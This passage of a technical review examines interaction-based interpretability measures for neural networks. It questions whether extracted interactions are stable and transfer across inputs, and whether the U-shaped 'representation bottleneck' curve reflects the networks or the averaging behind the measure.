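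Ren and colleagues note that other researchers have used the probability itself or the network's loss, and say that their method works with any of these scores. It does, but the interactions will differ depending on the score. There is a good argument for log odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale, so an interaction represents an effect beyond their sum. Nearly all of the group's experiments use log odds, so their results are at least comparable with each other.

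Zhang and colleagues also allow the raw score a classifier gives one category before calculating probabilities. This score and the log odds can change differently when there are many categories. For example, a patch that makes "car" less likely raises the log odds of "motorbike", even if the raw score for "motorbike" stays the same.

With language models, researchers also choose which next word to explain. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of models, they used the word that both models ranked first. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to cases where the models agree, which may be where their interactions are most alike.

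### Finding the same concept in another input

A reusable concept has to appear in more than one input, so researchers need a way to recognise it in each one. They can't rely on its position, because the same position in another sentence or photograph may hold something unrelated.

The transfer tests avoid this problem by using data in which the variables already correspond across inputs. In a table, each column means the same thing in every row, and people had marked the parts in the photographs and 3D objects. The dictionaries that covered most of an input's salient interactions all come from such data.

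People therefore chose the input parts, such as "nose", and the tests measured only whether the network combined those parts in similar ways. The results could be the same even if the network had no unit or vector for "nose". Li and Zhang say that the interactions also transfer when the inputs are patches of similar pixels, but they support this with a few pictures rather than a measured rate.

In *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report transfer without having annotators mark parts of the images. They studied networks that generate images, divided each image into a grid of 36 patches and picked nine at random from the main object. Three of their four networks generate faces of people or cats, in which the eyes and mouth tend to be in similar places. The framing of the pictures may therefore largely replace the marking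 that annotators did in the other studies.

Comparing two networks on the same input avoids the matching problem, but it only measures whether both networks encode the same concepts for one sentence, not whether either network uses those concepts again in the next sentence.

For text, researchers could match variables by content. The closest existing example is the sentence "It is not too fast and not too slow", where both instances of "not too" had large positive effects. To test this properly, researchers would need to collect hundreds of sentences containing the same phrase and check whether its effect stayed similar. For "green hand", they should also include sentences about hands covered in green paint, where the interaction should weaken or disappear.

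Until someone does this, the evidence for reuse covers only narrow categories with parts people have named. It does not show that a language model has a general stock of word combinations it applies wherever they occur. Sparse autoencoders have an advantage here because each feature is the same direction in every text.

### Whether the interactions are stable

Finding the same concepts across inputs and networks only partly answers these worries, because artefacts of masking could recur too. A grey rectangle over the eyes looks much the same in every photograph, and two networks trained on the same faces could react to it in the same way.

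Other evidence counts against the idea that masking creates all the interactions. Li and Zhang found that interactions recurred less when they trained networks on wrong labels, though they masked the inputs in the same way. Ren and colleagues found an average interaction strength of 5.53 in an ordinary image and 0.23 in white noise. So the interactions reflect both the data and the procedure, though how much each contributes remains an open question.

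Qin and colleagues came closest to measuring this directly, by changing only the formatting of prompts. They counted an interaction as stable if its effect kept its sign and stayed between half and twice its original size. When the new format changed the model's answer, only 2.7% to 6.8% of salient interactions were stable, and about half reversed their sign, as would be expected by chance. Some of these reversals are less dramatic than they sound, because an effect that drops to almost zero can end up with either sign.

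A different prompt can change what the model does, so this tests the model as well as the method. But masking half the words changes a prompt far more than a different separator does, and the choice of replacement could matter at least as much. Large sets are probably the most vulnerable, because they magnify noise in the scores. When Li and Zhang altered images of digits to fool a network, their measure of sensitivity rose from 0.81 for single variables to 14.89 for sets of six.

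Qin and colleagues varied part of their procedure. They tried 16 thresholds for what counts as salient, and the ranking of the 50 models by sensitivity hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. Their main conclusions also held when they analysed only the informative words or merged related words into phrases. These checks support general claims about interactions, such as that small ones are more stable, but they don't show that any particular interaction would still be found if the procedure changed.

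A short search found no study that tested this directly. Each of the missing experiments would keep the network and the inputs fixed and change one decision:

- **Baseline:** extract interactions with zero, average and learned baselines, and measure how many salient ones keep their sign and approximate size.
- **Layer:** mask the same regions in the image and at several depths in the network.
- **Score:** compare log odds with the raw score for the category.
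- **Variables:** calculate effects for small patches, add them up to predict the effects for whole parts, and compare the prediction with effects measured by masking the parts directly with a different replacement.

Selecting words at random, as Lou and colleagues did, makes another test easy. A researcher could draw a second set of ten words from the same prompt, including five of the first ten, and check whether the interactions among those five remain.

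## Whether the weak middle belongs to the network or to the measure

The representation bottleneck hypothesis rests on a curve, J⁽ᵐ⁾, that combines interactions and dips at medium context sizes. The dip could mean that networks fail to learn something, or it could come from the averaging used to compute J⁽ᵐ⁾. One way to tell is to compute the curve for functions whose interactions are already known, which requires a formula relating context size to set size.

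### From set size to context size

The joint effect Δv(i, j, S) combines four scores, and each score is a sum of AND effects. The effects of sets that lack i or j cancel, because they appear with a plus sign as often as with a minus sign. This leaves

Δv(i, j, S) = Σ I(T ∪ {i, j}), summed over all subsets T of S.

So an AND interaction counts if it contains the pair and all its other members are visible. Averaging over every context of size m gives

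I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = Σ pₘ(T) · I(T ∪ {i, j}), summed over all sets T of other variables,

where pₘ(T) is the chance that a random context of m variables includes every member of T. If T has t members, this chance is

[m(m − 1)…(m − t + 1)] / [(n − 2)(n − 3)…(n − t − 1)],

or roughly (m / (n − 2))ᵗ for long inputs. In the "green hand" sentence, a third of the contexts of size one contain "a", so the pair interaction is 1.2 + 0.6/3 = 1.4, the same as the direct average.

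Deng and colleagues published a version of this formula that sums over all context sizes, which hides the shape of the curve. An appendix to *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), another version of the paper on learned baselines, similarly breaks down the effects of single variables by context size.

The table applies the formula to 12 variables, as in the census data. It shows how much an AND interaction with an effect of 1 adds to the pair interaction of two of its members:

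| Set size | m = 0 | m = 5 | m = 8 | m = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |

No row peaks in the middle. A set of six is medium-sized but has almost no influence on the pair interaction at medium context sizes. The curve starts on the left at the pair's own effect and ends on the right at the sum of every AND effect that includes the pair. It can fall from its left end only if some of the larger interactions have the opposite sign to the pair's own effect.

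### Dips without large concepts

If a network has no interactions among more than two variables, each pair interaction is the same at every context size, so J⁽ᵐ⁾ does not change with m.

Now suppose that a pair has an effect of +1 and that the three-variable interactions containing it add up to −2. A random context includes any given third variable with probability m/(n − 2), so the pair interaction is

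1 − 2m/(n − 2).

This falls from +1 in an empty context to 0 in the middle and −1 in the largest context. Because J⁽ᵐ⁾ uses absolute values, its curve is a symmetric U, even though no interaction involves more than three variables.

A very ordinary function behaves this way. Let x be the fraction of an image that is visible, and let the score be 3x² − 2x³. The score rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again at the end:

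| Fraction visible | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.16 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 |

With 12 variables, every pair interaction is exactly proportional to 1 − m/5, the same line as above. Two patches reinforce each other when few others are visible and make each other partly redundant when nearly all are. In the middle, at m = 5, the score rises at a steady rate, so the patches don't interact. The function has no concepts, since every patch counts equally.

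If people learn most from patches in the middle range, as Deng and colleagues argue, a person's confidence would follow an S-shaped curve like this one, and their pair interactions would also be weakest in the middle. The U-shaped curve is therefore not evidence of a gap between networks and human vision.

Medium-sized concepts can produce a dip too. Suppose the score is the sum of an AND of six variables out of 12 and an OR of the same six, each with an effect of 1. For any two of the six, the OR contributes an interaction of −1 when none of the other four is visible, because either variable alone satisfies it. The AND contributes +1 when all of the other four are visible. When five of the other ten variables are visible, each situation arises in only 2.4% of contexts, and the two contributions cancel. The function contains only half-sized concepts, yet its pair interactions are strong at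 both ends and average zero in the middle.

### What averaging does to random scores

The other possible source of a dip is cancellation between contexts. J⁽ᵐ⁾ averages a pair's joint effect over contexts before taking the absolute value, and there are far more contexts of medium size than of any other size.

The extreme case is a table of random scores, with an independent random number for each masked input. For any one pair, the joint effects in different contexts are then independent too, because no two of them use the same score. Averaging k of them divides their typical size by √k. With 12 variables, the expected curve is as follows:

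| Context size m | Number of contexts | J⁽ᵐ⁾ for random scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.3 |

So a function that has learned nothing has a deep U-shaped curve across context sizes, yet the total strength of its AND interactions is greatest at a set size of seven. The function would seem to neglect medium-sized combinations if we looked only at context size, but to specialise in them if we looked only at set size.

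Averaging is a less convincing explanation for the photographs. Deng and colleagues used at most 100 random contexts for each pair at each of their 13 context sizes. If the scores were random, averaging over that many contexts would make J⁽ᵐ⁾ equally low at all 11 sizes between the two ends, at about a tenth of its value at the ends. Deng and colleagues instead describe strong interactions below 0.1n and weak ones around 0.5n, so the curve must already be falling within those 11 sizes.

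Their stability check supports the same conclusion. When they kept 100 pairs fixed and drew new contexts, the results changed by less than 5% on average. A rough calculation suggests the change would be about 7% if the values in the middle were only what remained after random effects cancelled. Real photographs therefore seem to produce at least some consistent joint effects, though many others may still cancel.

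Researchers could separate weak joint effects from strong ones that cancel by taking the absolute value of each effect before averaging over contexts. The dip would then disappear for random scores but remain for the S-shaped function. Deng and colleagues tried a second version of J⁽ᵐ⁾, and the curves hardly changed, but that version only normalises each image separately and still averages over contexts first. Neither bottleneck paper reports a version that takes absolute values first.

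### Untrained networks

Untrained networks are another useful comparison, because they have learned nothing from the data. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the U-shape "emerges early", by the tenth pass through the training data, but they don't describe the curve before training.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the curves of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that interactions in small and large contexts were already much stronger than those in medium ones when the weights were random. MLP-Mixer, an image classifier that connects all the patches of an image instead of scanning it through small windows, started with a similar curve. Training changed neither curve much.

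Wu and colleagues attribute the weak middle to the small windows of convolutional networks, which favour local patterns. That may explain some differences between trained networks, but it can't explain why an untrained MLP-Mixer also has a weak middle. The measure itself and the way any network with random weights responds to masking are better candidate explanations. A U-shaped curve in a trained image classifier therefore isn't enough to show that training caused the curve.

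Wu and colleagues' results for molecules are the best evidence that the measure does not always produce a dip at medium contexts. The graph network EGNN had its strongest interactions in small contexts before training and in medium ones after it.

Two differences make this comparison less direct. Wu and colleagues count the pair itself as part of the context and leave out the empty context, so the left end of their curve is missing. For the movements of individual atoms and particles, they measure how much the prediction for one particle changes when another is removed. This isn't a pair interaction, and they take its magnitude before averaging, so only the results for whole molecules and for the total energy of physical systems bear on the bottleneck.

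A short search found no other outside critique of the hypothesis. Li and colleagues measured similar curves for MogaNet and, using Deng and colleagues' code, for masked image modelling. These count as partial replications for image classifiers, but Siyuan Li worked on both papers and on the graph network paper, so the teams overlap. The range treated as the middle also varies between papers. The MogaNet paper puts it between 0.2n and 0.8n, while the improvement from masked image modelling in a vision transformer began at 0.05n, which Deng and colleagues call low.

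### The assumptions of the theorem

Deng and colleagues' theorem attributes the dip to training, when gradients from many different contexts point in different directions and cancel. J⁽ᵐ⁾ involves an average over the same contexts, so it could shrink by the same factor even if training had no effect. The match they report between the predicted and measured curves therefore only weakly supports the theorem.

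Averaging alone predicts a symmetrical U, whereas the theorem predicts a lopsided one. The census data would have been a good test of this difference, because they have few enough variables that the actual number could be used. In 2021, however, Deng and colleagues compared the curves only for ImageNet, where they had to replace the number of patches with a smaller effective number, n′.

The theorem predicts a dip in learning strength for any reasonable n′, but the depth of the dip depends heavily on n′, which nobody has measured independently. For contexts of half the maximum size, the predicted learning strength is 0.13 of its value in an empty context if n′ is 8, and 0.002 if n′ is 20.

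The cancellation depends on two assumptions about the gradients. One is that they average zero. Deng and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18, using 10 pairs and 1,000 contexts for each of 10 images, and the results supported it.

The test averaged over different pairs as well as different contexts. Suppose one pair pushes the weights in the same direction in every context, and another pair always pushes them in the opposite direction. The overall average is zero, but nothing cancels within either pair, and a network could learn both interactions easily at any context size. To show cancellation, the average would have to be near zero for each pair separately.

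The proof also assumes, in a single clause, that the pulls from different contexts are independent. This assumption is untested and unlikely to hold exactly, because the contexts overlap. Two random contexts of five variables out of ten share 2.5 variables on average, and two contexts of nine share at least eight.

Even a weak correlation changes the prediction. If the correlation between any two contexts is ρ, averaging over k contexts multiplies the typical pull by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) instead of 1/√k. The table shows the relative learning strength for 12 variables with no correlation and with a correlation of 0.1:

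| Context size m | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.176 |
| 8 | 0.041 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the U shape nearly disappears. Learning strength falls across almost the whole range from the smallest contexts to the largest, and medium contexts are easier to learn than large ones. Real correlations probably vary with context size, so the right-hand column is only an illustration. It still shows that the theorem can't establish a bottleneck until someone measures how similar the gradients from different contexts are.

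Wu and colleagues raise different objections, not all of which succeed. They say the formula would give the two ends about the same strength if it left out the empty context, but the left end would still be √(n − 2) times as high, or ten times for 102 variables. They also say the theorem relies on gradients following a normal distribution, but the published proof does not require this.

Their complaint that gradients depend on context size and on the network's design is sounder. In Deng and colleagues' own test, the pulls varied more in larger contexts. Wu and colleagues add that, taken literally, the formula implies that networks with hundreds of inputs can learn only interactions in small contexts, yet networks do well at predicting how proteins fit together. Using a smaller n′ avoids this problem, but the formula then no longer gives a precise prediction.

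### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Networks trained to have strong interactions in medium contexts were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Accuracy again stayed within about one percentage point when Deng and colleagues combined several of their extra losses.

We can't conclude from the accuracies that interactions in medium contexts are just as useful as the others, because the test photographs were complete and J⁽ᵐ⁾ depends mostly on how the network responds to incomplete ones. The S-shaped score and a score equal to x, the fraction visible, both give a complete image a score of 1, even though the first has a U-shaped curve and the second has no interactions. Training can therefore change the curve considerably by changing a network's responses to masked images, while leaving its answers for whole images almost the same.

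Wu and colleagues raise a related objection to the extra losses, which require a network to classify an image with many of its patches missing. A picture of a horse may still show a horse without some of its patches, but a molecule that loses several atoms is a different molecule with different properties. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the connections in their graph networks instead of adding a loss.

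### How far the two accounts of learning conflict

According to the rival account, larger sets of variables are harder for networks to learn. This seems to contradict the right-hand side of the U only if strong interactions in large contexts mean that the network has learned large concepts. The formula shows that they need not mean this, since a pair and a few trios can produce the whole curve. Deng and colleagues encouraged the inference in 2021 when they wrote that networks easily encode complex interactions in which "massive variables participate".

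The 2025 paper describes the curve more carefully, as the behaviour of the same pair in different contexts. Under that description, both accounts can be true of the same network. It could learn mostly small sets, as the rival account predicts, and still have a U-shaped curve if the trios tend to oppose the pairs. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, and it cites neither of the 2023 papers on why large sets are hard to learn, although Deng worked on all three.

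The accounts also agree about overfitting. The right end of the curve includes every AND interaction that contains the pair, so training a network to have weak interactions in large contexts should remove many of its large sets. Deng and colleagues found that such networks had a smaller gap between training and test loss, as expected under the rival account.

The two findings could still conflict about what happens during training. In the two-phase account, a network first loses most of its medium and large interactions. If pairs dominate what is left, the curve should flatten then and bend again when larger sets return. But Deng and colleagues report that the curve hardly changes after the tenth pass through the data. Both findings can be right if the remaining trios oppose the pairs strongly enough, or if the first phase ends before the tenth pass.

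Researchers could settle this with one network. An input with 12 variables has 4,096 masked versions, and the network's scores on them are enough to calculate every AND effect and every pair interaction exactly. Researchers could track both throughout training, starting from random weights, to see which AND interactions cause the dip. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Deng and colleagues already calculated all the AND effects for five-layer networks trained on the census and television data, but they used them to show that most were close to zero and did not use them to explain the curve.
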